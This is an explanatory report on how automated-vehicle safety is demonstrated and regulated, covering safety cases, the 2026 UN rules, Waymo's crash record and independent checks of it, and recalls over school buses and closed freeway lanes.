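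Developers can shorten the test distance by accepting less certainty, but this is harder to defend. An example in ISO 21448 uses 67 per cent confidence, which cuts the distance by almost two thirds compared with 95 per cent but gives a system exactly at the limit a 33 per cent chance of passing by luck. Sequential testing keeps that chance low and lets developers check the results as they go, so they need not start again after every failure. However, at 99 per cent confidence, it can reduce the minimum distance only if the developer accepts that more than about 92 per cent of systems that meet a stricter target will fail the test.

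Passing 10,000 scenarios doesn't correspond to any particular number of miles, so the results of scenario tests have to be converted into a failure rate. In a method by de Gelder and others, engineers estimate how often each kind of scenario occurs per hour, simulate the car's response, and add up the expected failures. If the car meets two cut-ins an hour and crashes in one of every 10 million, cut-ins contribute 2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes an hour. The total leaves out any kind of scenario that isn't on the list, however dangerous it is.

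Betschinske and colleagues found no approach that could fully replace road testing, for either driver assistance or automated driving. Continental, a car parts maker that would save money if such an approach existed, funded the study. The researchers describe their ratings of the ten approaches as subjective. They expect scenario testing to become much more important, but it would still depend on road data, because engineers need the data to check for scenarios missing from their list. They also suggest combining approaches, for example by replaying recordings from demanding routes and looking for events that precede failures.

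## How a safety case is built and judged

No single method can show that a car is safe enough, so a developer has to combine test miles, proofs, simulations and reliability calculations, and explain in a safety case how they fit together. HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023) recommends that makers of low-speed automated vehicles submit such a case to the regulator. This would let the makers choose their own methods, but they would have to explain why the evidence as a whole is complete enough to support the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe overall.

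A *claim* is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the brakes can stop the car before the crossing". *Evidence* is a record that is relevant to the claim, such as a report on track tests. The *argument* is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. *Context* defines the words and sets the scope, and an *assumption* is a statement taken as true without support.

### One claim about crossings

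A hypothetical company runs 100 robotaxis in one town, on mapped roads with a 30 mph limit. Its safety case claims that the vehicle yields to pedestrians at unsignalled crossings in its operational design domain (ODD). The context for this claim must define its terms. The town has 40 such crossings. An encounter begins if somebody is on the crossing or waiting at the kerb when the car is 35 metres away. At 30 mph, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 3.5 m/s² stops in about 32 metres, so it can stop before the crossing. To yield, it must do so and wait until the person is across.

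The company allows ten failures per million encounters, which is one failure every 50 days for a fleet with 2,000 encounters a day. Most of these failures would make somebody wait or step back, but the company still has to justify the allowed rate against its acceptance criterion for collisions.

This definition of an encounter leaves out anyone who reaches the kerb later, such as a child who runs out when the car is 10 metres away. The full case needs another claim to cover these people. Assessors should read the context closely, because a developer can make almost any claim true by defining the hard cases out of it.

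The argument follows the steps the car has to get right, and each step has a share of the ten failures.

| Sub-claim | Failures allowed per million | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The car knows a crossing is ahead | 1 | A survey of all 40 crossings, checked against the map |
| It detects the person by 35 metres | 6 | 500,000 recorded encounters with no misses |
| It decides to stop | 1 | A proof about the stopping rule, which is written code |
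| Its brakes stop it in time | 1 | Track tests in rain, with worn tyres and a full load |
| It still stops after a part has failed | 1 | Failure-rate calculations, and tests with parts disabled |

If these steps are all that matter, the car can fail to yield only when at least one of them fails, so its failure rate cannot exceed their total of ten, whether or not the failures are independent. The figure of 500,000 encounters comes from applying the formula for failure-free miles, which divides three by the failure rate, here six per million. The fleet would need 250 days to collect that many.

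The argument also needs assumptions. One is that next year's pedestrians will resemble those in the recordings. Another is that the road will never be more slippery than the test track, which is reasonable only if the company stops running its cars when there is ice.

### Three defeaters

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the reasoning. A reviewer of this case might start with the claim about the map, which would be false if the council painted a new crossing overnight. If that happened once a year and the company took a day to update its map, about one in 41 encounters that day would be at the new crossing. Averaged over the year, 67 encounters per million would be at a crossing missing from the map, far above the limit of one per million. The company could respond by having the car's cameras look for unmapped crossings. If they missed a new crossing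 in one approach out of 100, the rate would fall to 0.67 per million, but the company would need evidence for that one-in-100 figure.

The reviewer might also doubt the recordings. If an encounter was recorded only when the car's own detector registered a pedestrian, any pedestrian it missed would be absent from the record, and "no misses" would mean very little. The company could put fixed cameras at the crossings and pay people to check the footage. Suppose they checked 50,000 encounters and found no misses. That would support an upper limit of 60 misses per million encounters, ten times what the sub-claim allows. The company would have to continue until it reached 500,000 encounters or make a weaker claim.

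Finally, the car could fail to yield even if all five sub-claims were true, because they cover its approach to the crossing but not what happens after it stops. It might wait for one pedestrian and set off just as a second stepped out. The company would have to add a sixth sub-claim about moving off, and might allow two failures per million for it. To keep the total at ten, the company could cut the allowance for detection from six to four, which would raise the number of encounters it needs from 500,000 to 750,000.

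### Drawing the argument

Many safety engineers draw such arguments in goal structuring notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. The claim about yielding would go in a rectangle at the top, with rounded boxes beside it for context, such as the definition of an encounter. A parallelogram underneath would state the strategy of arguing over each step in turn. Below that would come a rectangle for each sub-claim, and below each rectangle a circle naming the evidence. Ovals marked with an A hold the assumptions. Solid arrowheads point from a claim to its support, and hollow ones point to its context. A small diamond under a rectangle means that the claim has no support yet. The 2021 edition of the GSN standard also allows diagrams to include defeaters, which are challenges to a claim.

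A diagram like this makes unsupported claims easy to spot, but not missing ones. The first version of the crossing diagram, for example, would have looked complete without the claim about moving off.

### UL 4600

UL 4600 is meant to prevent such omissions by listing many topics that a safety case must address. According to UL, these include risk analysis, testing, data integrity, the tools engineers used, and how the machine interacts with people who aren't driving it. The standard also covers the vehicle's whole life. For the crossing claim, the company would have to explain how it knows its labelling software is accurate, and who will notice worn brake pads when there is no driver to feel them. The developer may use any technology and design process and draw on other standards such as ISO 26262.

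UL 4600 also requires an independent assessment. The assessor can work for the developer if they are sufficiently independent of the team that built the vehicle.

UL 4600 sets no acceptable level of risk and no pass/fail criteria for safety. A company could set a limit of ten failures to yield per million encounters, or 1,000, and still conform to the standard if the assessor accepted its justification. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected to a similar freedom in draft EU rules on automated driving, arguing that regulators should set acceptable safety levels and manufacturers should have to show that they meet them. However, UL 4600 covers farm machines, mining vehicles and light drones as well as robotaxis, and one figure could not suit them all. UL expected later standards to adapt it to particular products. Until a regulator or one of those standards sets a limit, the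 developer chooses the limit it is judged against.

### A method for learned components

The sub-claim about detection depends on a neural network. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at York set out how to argue for such a component in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2021), usually known as AMLAS. It has six stages, which for the crossing detector might go like this:

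1. Engineers define the network's job in the car and the safety requirement that applies to it, which is to detect each person by 35 metres.
2. They turn this into requirements they can test on the network itself, such as how precisely it must locate a person in an image, and in what light.
3. They collect data and argue that it is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Wheelchairs and dark coats have to appear often enough.
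4. They train the network, and record and justify their choices.
5. They verify it on data that the people who trained it have not used.
6. They install it in the car, check that it works with the real cameras, and plan how the car will respond if conditions depart from what they assumed.

Each stage produces evidence and comes with a ready-made pattern of argument for presenting it. The patterns help engineers notice a missing step, but engineers must supply the content. They still have to decide whether the data are "complete", which raises all the difficulties of test coverage. The second stage is also hard because a network's mistakes tend to cluster.

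In *Ergo, SMIRK is safe* (2023), Borg and colleagues applied all six stages to an experimental emergency brake and published the software along with the safety case, so anyone can check their work. But the brake operated only in a simulator, under a narrow set of conditions, so the case was far simpler than one for a robotaxi.

### What outsiders can see of Waymo's case

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò and colleagues, 2023) describes how Waymo makes its safety case. The top-level goal is the absence of unreasonable risk. Waymo looks for hazards in the car's hardware and software, in the way it drives, and in the running of the service, which would include a car stranded at a junction. It revises the case as it learns from operation. It also checks whether the reasoning supports the top-level goal and whether each piece of evidence can be trusted.

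The paper explains how the case is organised, but Waymo has not published the whole case with its evidence and thresholds. Aurora, which develops automated lorries, has published a tree of the claims in its framework but kept most of the evidence private. A reader of such a tree might notice that it omits moving off from a crossing, but could not discover that the car's own detector had selected the 500,000 encounters.

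Companies have reason to keep this evidence secret, since competitors could learn a lot about their technology from it. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026), whose members run state licensing agencies, proposed a compromise. It asked US regulators to require that an independent third party review each safety case and that the developer publish a summary, with protection for confidential business information.

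### The Nimrod and confirmation bias

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people aboard died. BAE Systems had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft over the previous few years, but had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry, Charles Haddon-Cave found that leaking fuel had probably ignited on a hot air duct. He concluded that a careful safety case would have identified this danger and prevented the accident. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm it.

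Nancy Leveson, who ran the 27-program experiment with Knight, thinks the method encourages this mistake. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that engineers who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and tend to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. In the crossing example, an engineer with this confirmation bias would count 500,000 successes without asking who had chosen the encounters. In hazard analysis, engineers instead look for ways the system could hurt somebody.

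Independent review is the usual remedy, but Haddon-Cave found that the independent adviser on the Nimrod case, QinetiQ, had supported it without properly checking BAE Systems' work. He wanted safety cases to be shorter, easier to understand and written by people who know the equipment, but he didn't recommend abandoning them. He suggested calling them "risk cases" so that authors would look for danger.

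### Putting a number on confidence

Some researchers have tried to calculate how confident an assessor should be in the top claim. A crude method is to multiply the confidence in each sub-claim. If an assessor is 95 per cent confident in each of the five sub-claims about crossings, the result is 0.95⁵, or 77 per cent. Adding the sixth sub-claim, also at 95 per cent, improves the case but lowers the result to 74 per cent, and deleting the sub-claim about brakes would raise it again.

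Graydon and Holloway showed in *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (2017) that more sophisticated proposals could also give implausible results. Supporters had usually offered an example with a sensible result, but no experiment or study of past cases. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the techniques need more validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system.

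Their objection does not apply to the failure rates in the crossing example, which describe how often the car does something. Confidence in the argument also depends on whether a sub-claim is missing, which cannot be calculated from the listed sub-claims alone.

### Looking for defeaters

Bloomfield and Rushby answer several of these criticisms in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They want each step in the argument to be deductive wherever possible, so that a claim must be true if its sub-claims are true. The first version of the crossing argument fails this test. They also want authors and reviewers to search for defeaters and record each one with its answer. The case is ready when authors and reviewers can think of no credible new information that would change the decision.

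Bloomfield and Rushby use probability mainly to weigh individual pieces of evidence. They ask how much more likely a result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a good detector has a 99 per cent chance of passing a test on clear daytime images and a bad one has a 90 per cent chance. An assessor who began with even odds that the detector was good should be only 52 per cent confident after it passed. If a harder test, with people in dark coats on wet nights, passed 95 per cent of good detectors and 5 per cent of bad ones, an assessor who began with the same odds should be 95 per cent confident after a pass. A team that collects only favourable evidence will tend to choose the first test, and this calculation shows that passing it is weak evidence.

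Reviewers can't be sure of finding every defeater, just as engineers can't be sure of finding every hazardous scenario, but reviewers from different backgrounds should find more defeaters. A blind pedestrian, a bus driver and a software engineer would probably raise different doubts about the crossing.

There is little empirical evidence that safety cases make anything safer. Leveson complained of this in 2011, and nobody seems to have run a convincing controlled comparison since. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988, but it also moved responsibility for offshore safety to a new regulator, so the effect of the safety cases is hard to isolate. A direct test for cars is infeasible because comparing the death rates of two fleets, one with safety cases and one without, would take billions of miles of driving.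 Researchers could more easily plant mistakes in safety cases and count how many the reviewers caught.

### The UN rules of June 2026

Governments have nevertheless made the safety case central to the first global rules for automated driving. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum in Geneva adopted one set of requirements as both UN Regulation 185, under a 1958 agreement on approving vehicles, and Global Technical Regulation 26, under a separate 1998 agreement. Japan's representative said the rules rely more on a management system, a safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, which includes extracts from the forum's reports.

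The *safety management system* comprises the responsibilities and procedures by which a company controls safety, from development until the vehicles leave service. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's account of the January 2026 draft, explains that the system must undergo periodic independent audits, internal and external. Under proposed guidance recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, the authority would check, among other things, that the company's safety policy recognises the risks of its work and describes how the company involves staff in a culture of safety. Auditors can more easily establish that such a policy exists than whether an engineer would feel able to delay a launch.

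The safety case must show that the ADS is free from unreasonable risk. The draft set general requirements for driving, for example that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision" and that the system try to reduce the severity of a collision it can't avoid. The proposed guidance would let manufacturers choose how to compare the vehicle with a competent and careful human driver. One company could use a simulated reference driver, and another could use a list of behaviours expected of careful drivers. The guidance does not rank these approaches, so two companies might reach different standards for the same crossing.

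In May 2026, the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". The experts noted that the draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. Some asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and they postponed the question to a later meeting.

The evidence must come from simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. Manufacturers must show that their simulators are credible and understand where the simulators are not. The authorities can ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests. Cars must also store safety-related data, which investigators can retrieve after a crash.

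After release, manufacturers must monitor their vehicles, investigate safety-related events and report them to the authorities. A precise safety case makes this monitoring more useful. Under the crossing claim, there should be at most one failure to yield every 50 days on average. If the company recorded five in 50 days, it would have good reason to think the claim was false, because even at the highest rate the claim permits, five or more would occur in only about 0.4 per cent of such periods.

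Companies can also monitor *safety performance indicators*, which include warning signs such as near misses. A European Commission study summarised by GlobalAutoRegs tested some of these indicators on records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead was the better of the two measures reported, and would rank a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88 per cent of the time (a score of 0.883). The records come from people's driving rather than from automated cars.

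### Who judges, and from when

Under the 1958 agreement, one country's approval authority assesses the vehicle and the others accept its decision. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that manufacturers will be able to sell an approved vehicle in the other countries "without further controls". According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), Britain's representative told Switzerland that the rules on an authority's competence would apply only to the country that grants an approval, not to those that accept it. Accepting one authority's decision means a company doesn't have to defend the same safety case dozens of times, but a mistake by that authority could put an unsafe car on the roads of many countries. ETSC raised a related concern about the EU draft, asking how an authority in one country would check that a car obeys the traffic rules of another.

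Approval also leaves national tests in place, such as the one in Britain's Automated Vehicles Act.

Regulation 185 is due to enter into force at the end of January 2027. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News had expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote. However, an official notice dated 30 July 2026 gave the countries in the 1958 agreement six months to object (United Nations, 2026). Blocking the regulation would take objections from more than a fifth of the 62 parties, which means at least 13. This is unlikely, since the countries that voted in June did so unanimously. A country that objects or declines to apply the regulation is not bound by it.

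The 1998 agreement, by contrast, does not require countries to recognise one another's approvals. The United States, Canada and China were among 13 countries that voted to add the rules to it. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country is expected to begin its own process for adopting some or all of the text. If it decides that it can't, it must give its reasons in writing. China told the drafting group that its national rules would follow the draft and add more detailed requirements.

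### Type approval and self-certification

Countries that use type approval check a vehicle before anyone can sell it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets such rules for fully automated vehicles in the EU. In the United States, the manufacturer certifies that each vehicle meets the federal safety standards and attaches a label, without government approval in advance. NHTSA tests vehicles and investigates defects once they are on the market. *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2026) points out that under type approval, bad evidence therefore does its damage in the file of tests and inspections that the authority reads before sale, whereas under self-certification it does so in the reports that the regulator later checks for defects.

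A European authority could read the robotaxi company's claim about crossings, ask who had chosen the 500,000 encounters, and demand a demonstration before the first car carried a passenger. In the US, no federal standard covers how well an ADS must drive, so the company would have nothing to certify on that point. NHTSA could still investigate if the cars failed to yield, as it did after the Santa Monica collision, but by then people would already have been at risk. But an American company can release an improved car without waiting for an authority's approval.

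Sidley is almost certain that the United States will not copy the UN text into its regulations. Federal law requires US vehicle standards to be specific and objective, and "free from unreasonable risk" is neither. The firm still expects the text to influence what American regulators regard as credible evidence. In July 2026, NHTSA asked for comments on new voluntary guidance that may include chapters on safety cases and safety management systems. The comment period runs until July 2027.

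### One network and one claim

The UN's experts have begun a second phase of work, and Japan has asked them to consider end-to-end driving networks. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan is concerned, among other things, that people can see little of how these networks make decisions, and that it may be hard to reproduce a failure or find its cause after a crash.

With such a network, the company could no longer make separate claims in the crossing argument about recognising the crossing, detecting the person and deciding to stop. It could instead test all three as a single claim, with a combined allowance of eight failures per million. That would take 375,000 encounters without a failure, fewer than the 500,000 it needed for detection alone. But the proof about the stopping rule would no longer apply, because there would be no written rule, and the company would have to test the combined claim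 again whenever it retrained the network.

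## Evidence from vehicles in service

A safety case is a prediction of how a vehicle will behave on public roads, which can eventually be checked against the record of a large fleet. So far only Waymo has driven far enough and published enough for outsiders to do this. According to Waymo's online safety record, its robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The record compares the number of crashes, regardless of fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Waymo publishes the differences, from which the approximate numbers of crashes can be calculated.

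| Worst outcome of the crash | Human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 55 fewer (95%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 357 fewer (82%) |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 841 fewer (82%) |

Three serious crashes is a small number. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 per cent.

The reduction also depends on the type of crash. Human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, while Waymo had 15. For injury crashes with pedestrians, the figures are 93 and 7. The difference is smaller for front-to-rear crashes, at 169 and 88, and these now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) suggests why the difference is smaller. It covers 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag,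 and in 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, which the Waymo could do little to prevent.

### How Waymo builds its benchmark

Waymo starts with police crash records and traffic estimates for the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles, and it leaves out freeways because its driverless cars have driven few miles there. It then makes three adjustments.

First, it counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A robotaxi that also crashes after 100 miles does no worse than either car, but would look twice as bad if compared with the crash rate.

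Second, it gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Suppose people have 8 injury crashes per million miles downtown, where they do 10 per cent of their driving, and 2 in the suburbs, where they do the rest. Their average across the city is 2.6. A fleet that drove exactly as well as people but did 60 per cent of its driving downtown would have 5.6, so comparing it with the unadjusted average would make it look more than twice as dangerous as they are.

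Third, it allows for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, which NHTSA estimates at 32 per cent of the total. Dividing the reported number by 0.68 raises the benchmark by 47 per cent. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo doesn't correct the benchmarks for serious-injury crashes and airbag deployments, so those comparisons probably understate its reductions.

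The method follows the RAVE checklist (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation), a list of good practice for such studies that is on its way to becoming an international standard. One of its recommendations is to report crashes per mile rather than miles per crash. A fleet that averages 1 million miles per crash has 25 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers who average 750,000. A fleet that averages 500,000 miles per crash has 50 per cent fewer than human drivers who average 250,000. The gap in miles per crash is 250,000 in both cases, which hides the difference between the two reductions.

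Waymo's researchers have published the method in a peer-reviewed journal, most recently in a study of 56.7 million miles of driving. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, reports that this study sorted crashes into 11 types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at junctions. Peer reviewers can judge whether the method is sound, but they don't normally audit the crash reports. Scanlon, the lead author of the RAVE checklist, also led Waymo's study of human benchmarks, so conforming to the checklist is not an independent endorsement.

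### What outsiders have found

The most thorough independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) corrected for under-reporting by removing the robotaxi crashes that most people would never have reported, rather than adding unreported human crashes. They read companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. The answer was "yes" or "maybe" for only 22 per cent.

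That left 64 crashes by driverless Waymos in about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower. Its rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

The two methods agree less well on San Francisco, where Waymo claims 90 per cent fewer injury crashes and the IIHS data show 76 per cent fewer. Much of the gap comes from the crash rates used for human drivers, which are 1.27 injury crashes per million miles in the IIHS data and 6.71 in Waymo's. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the streets its cars use most and adds unreported crashes. Waymo's approach is fairer in principle, but it makes the result depend heavily on the adjustments. Waymo publishes the data others would need to repeat them.

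Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because they have no occupants who could be injured. The Waymo was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes. Jang examined the more serious driverless crashes reported by all US operators and found that somebody was hurt in 28 per cent of them. The share was 44 per cent when the robotaxi had passengers, compared with 66 per cent for human drivers' crashes. If Waymo's 183 injury crashes rose in proportion to the increase from 28 to 44 per cent, there would be about 285, and the reduction would be 72 per cent. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes.

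Insurance claims provide a measure that doesn't depend on police records. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo studied claims that other people made against Waymo over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports that there were nine claims for property damage and two for injuries, 88 and 92 per cent fewer than for human drivers. Compared with people driving recent models, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent, which answers part of Koopman and Widen's objection that new robotaxis look good beside old cars. But human drivers would have had only about 25 injury claims over that distance, so given chance alone, the true reduction in injury claims could be anywhere from about 71 to 99 per cent.

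Critics quoted in a Los Angeles Times report, summarised by Quartz, point out that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance, that serious crashes are few, and that much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners. The IIHS study only partly answers the last criticism, since it relied on Waymo for mileage and crash descriptions. Those descriptions may favour the company. Jang used a language model to analyse operators' accounts of 26 crashes in which the point of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other vehicle. The model identified the automated vehicle as the striking vehicle in only seven.

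Waymo's record also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101 in the San Francisco area. According to Understanding AI, the car stopped in the right-hand lane, just past the entrance ramp. About two minutes later, an SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck reported back pain. The comparison appears to exclude this crash both because it happened on a freeway and because nothing hit the Waymo.

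### What the mileage says about deaths

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. News reports describe two fatal crashes before the end of June 2026:

- On 19 January 2025, an SUV ran at high speed into vehicles waiting at a red light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and one person died, according to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*.
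- On 14 September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian. A second vehicle then ran over the rider and fled, as Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025) recounts.

A third followed on 7 August 2026. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reports that a car in Dallas hit a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane.

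According to these accounts, Waymo's cars caused none of the deaths. The crashes still belong in the comparison, because the figures for human drivers also include those hit by someone else.

In the IIHS data, human drivers were in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or 22 times per billion miles. At that rate, they would have been in about six over the 271.3 million miles Waymo drove, before any adjustment for location. Waymo was in two, but a fleet with the human rate would be in two or fewer about 6 per cent of the time. The result is compatible with anything from 96 per cent fewer fatal crashes than human drivers to about 20 per cent more. Waymo has nearly reached the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure was for a fleet with no deaths.

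The 95 per cent reduction in serious crashes doesn't settle the question either. When humans drive, about one in ten of these crashes is fatal, whereas two of Waymo's three were probably the fatal crashes above. Three crashes are too few to establish a ratio, but they are a good reason not to assume that Waymo also has 95 per cent fewer deaths.

### Many versions, one record

The record pools every driverless mile, whatever software the car was running. An earlier edition from Waymo covered 170.7 million miles up to December 2025, so more than a third of the total is new. Subtracting one edition from the other gives about 64 injury crashes in the newer miles, again 82 per cent fewer than the roughly 360 that human drivers would have had. The newer miles added no serious crashes to the record, where human drivers would have had about 20. Some may be missing, because Waymo adds serious crashes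 only once it has the police report.

Recent software therefore seems about as safe as older software on average. But Jang's paper on insurance argues that each release changes the risk abruptly, and a bad release could go unnoticed in the total. At 4 million miles a week (Waymo, 2026), a version that doubled the rate of injury crashes for two weeks would add only about five crashes to the 64.

### Companies that publish no mileage

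Nobody can make the same comparison for other American robotaxi companies, because they publish little or no mileage and federal rules don't require them to. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes in which the ADS was in use within 30 seconds of the impact, which includes crashes where the system switched off just beforehand. At first the order covered almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside as it entered a car park. An amendment in June 2025 raised the threshold for property damage. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), companies must also report any crash that involves a pedestrian or cyclist, an airbag deployment, a vehicle being towed, a hospitalisation or a death.

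These reports can mislead when they leave out mileage. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) notes that Waymo's vehicles were in 536 of the 572 crashes involving automated vehicles in California by 19 November, which could reflect how much Waymo drives. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's accidents in Los Angeles tripled in a year as its fleet grew, even though its crash rate per mile is falling. Teoh and colleagues judged that Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had ten crashes worth reporting to the police, but that count doesn't show how safe Zoox is without the number of miles it drove.

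Comparing types of crash avoids part of this problem. When two vehicles driven by people collide front to rear, one strikes and the other is struck, so in these crashes human drivers as a group strike and are struck equally often. Jang found that automated vehicles struck the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle struck them from behind. Excluding the dominant operator, the figure was 14, but the data were so sparse that it could be anywhere from 0 to 45. The method can't be used to measure how often any company's cars crash.

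Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require mileage reports by month and place, and to mark one definitive report for each crash. They had to reduce 1,692 reports to 977 separate incidents by hand, which will become impractical as fleets grow. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey says the present system "isn't good enough" to monitor a large expansion continuously.

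### School buses

The federal order covers crashes, so companies don't have to report a car that breaks the law without hitting anything. The problem with stopped school buses became public in September 2025, when an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo driving around one. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that NHTSA opened an investigation the next month and concluded that there had probably been other cases, because Waymo's cars were driving 2 million miles a week.

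The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reported six incidents of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses in that city since May. The school district in Austin documented 19, including one in which a child who had just crossed in front of the Waymo was still in the road. By late November, Austin was averaging 1.5 incidents a week.

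The cars had usually detected the buses and slowed or stopped. Waymo's recall report, quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, explains that they then drove on because the software is designed to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. While waiting, a car could determine that it was blocking the school bus and should move. Moving aside is sensible behind a city bus that is about to pull out, but illegal beside a school bus with its stop arm extended. In ISO's terms, this looks like an insufficiency of specification, since nothing was broken and the cars were following a rule that engineers had written for good reasons.

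Waymo finished updating the software on 17 November 2025 and filed a recall of just over 3,000 vehicles in December. Cars stay on the road during such a recall because the remedy is a software update. In KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), the company's chief safety officer says he believes the update made the cars "better than human drivers in this important area", but gives no figures. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that Austin officials counted at least five more violations after Waymo said it had fixed the problem.

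In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query to review this repair. Reuters reported that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that NHTSA will look for the causes of the later incidents.

If Waymo is right that it has received no citations since March, that is meaningful evidence. There were about 24 school weeks between the start of March and the query, and at its earlier rate Austin alone would have had about 36 violations. By the zero-failure formula, no citations in 24 weeks supports an upper limit of about one every eight weeks. But somebody has to see an offence and act on it before a citation is issued, so there could have been more violations than citations. The citations also took at least three months to stop after the "fix".

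### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Before the launch, one of its engineering directors acknowledged that collisions at freeway speeds are more severe, and that construction and police activity can look different on freeways (quoted in Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*).

In April and May 2026, Waymo's cars failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones in Arizona and California. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes a passenger who said his car sped up as it entered a construction zone, with police in the distance. Waymo paused freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that the recall report described more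 than a dozen incursions. Waymo resumed freeway rides in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026).

On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered places where people were working, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo noted that nobody was hurt, and also suspended freeway rides in its other markets.

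Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One covers closed freeway lanes, and Waymo is still working on a remedy. The other concerns officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's signal and something then briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo had completed the update for this recall on 6 November.

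Water caused a similar problem. In May 2026, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were driving into flooded streets, and it has recalled more than 3,000 vehicles over standing water.

### Why both records can be true

A fleet can injure far fewer people than human drivers do and still break the same rule every week. Waymo (2026) estimates that its cars prevent about 13 injury crashes a week. Suppose one in every 200 illegal passes of a school bus injured a child. At 1.5 passes a week, that would be one injured child every two and a half years. This would not visibly change the fleet's average injury rate, but children getting off those buses would still be in real danger that the company could have removed.

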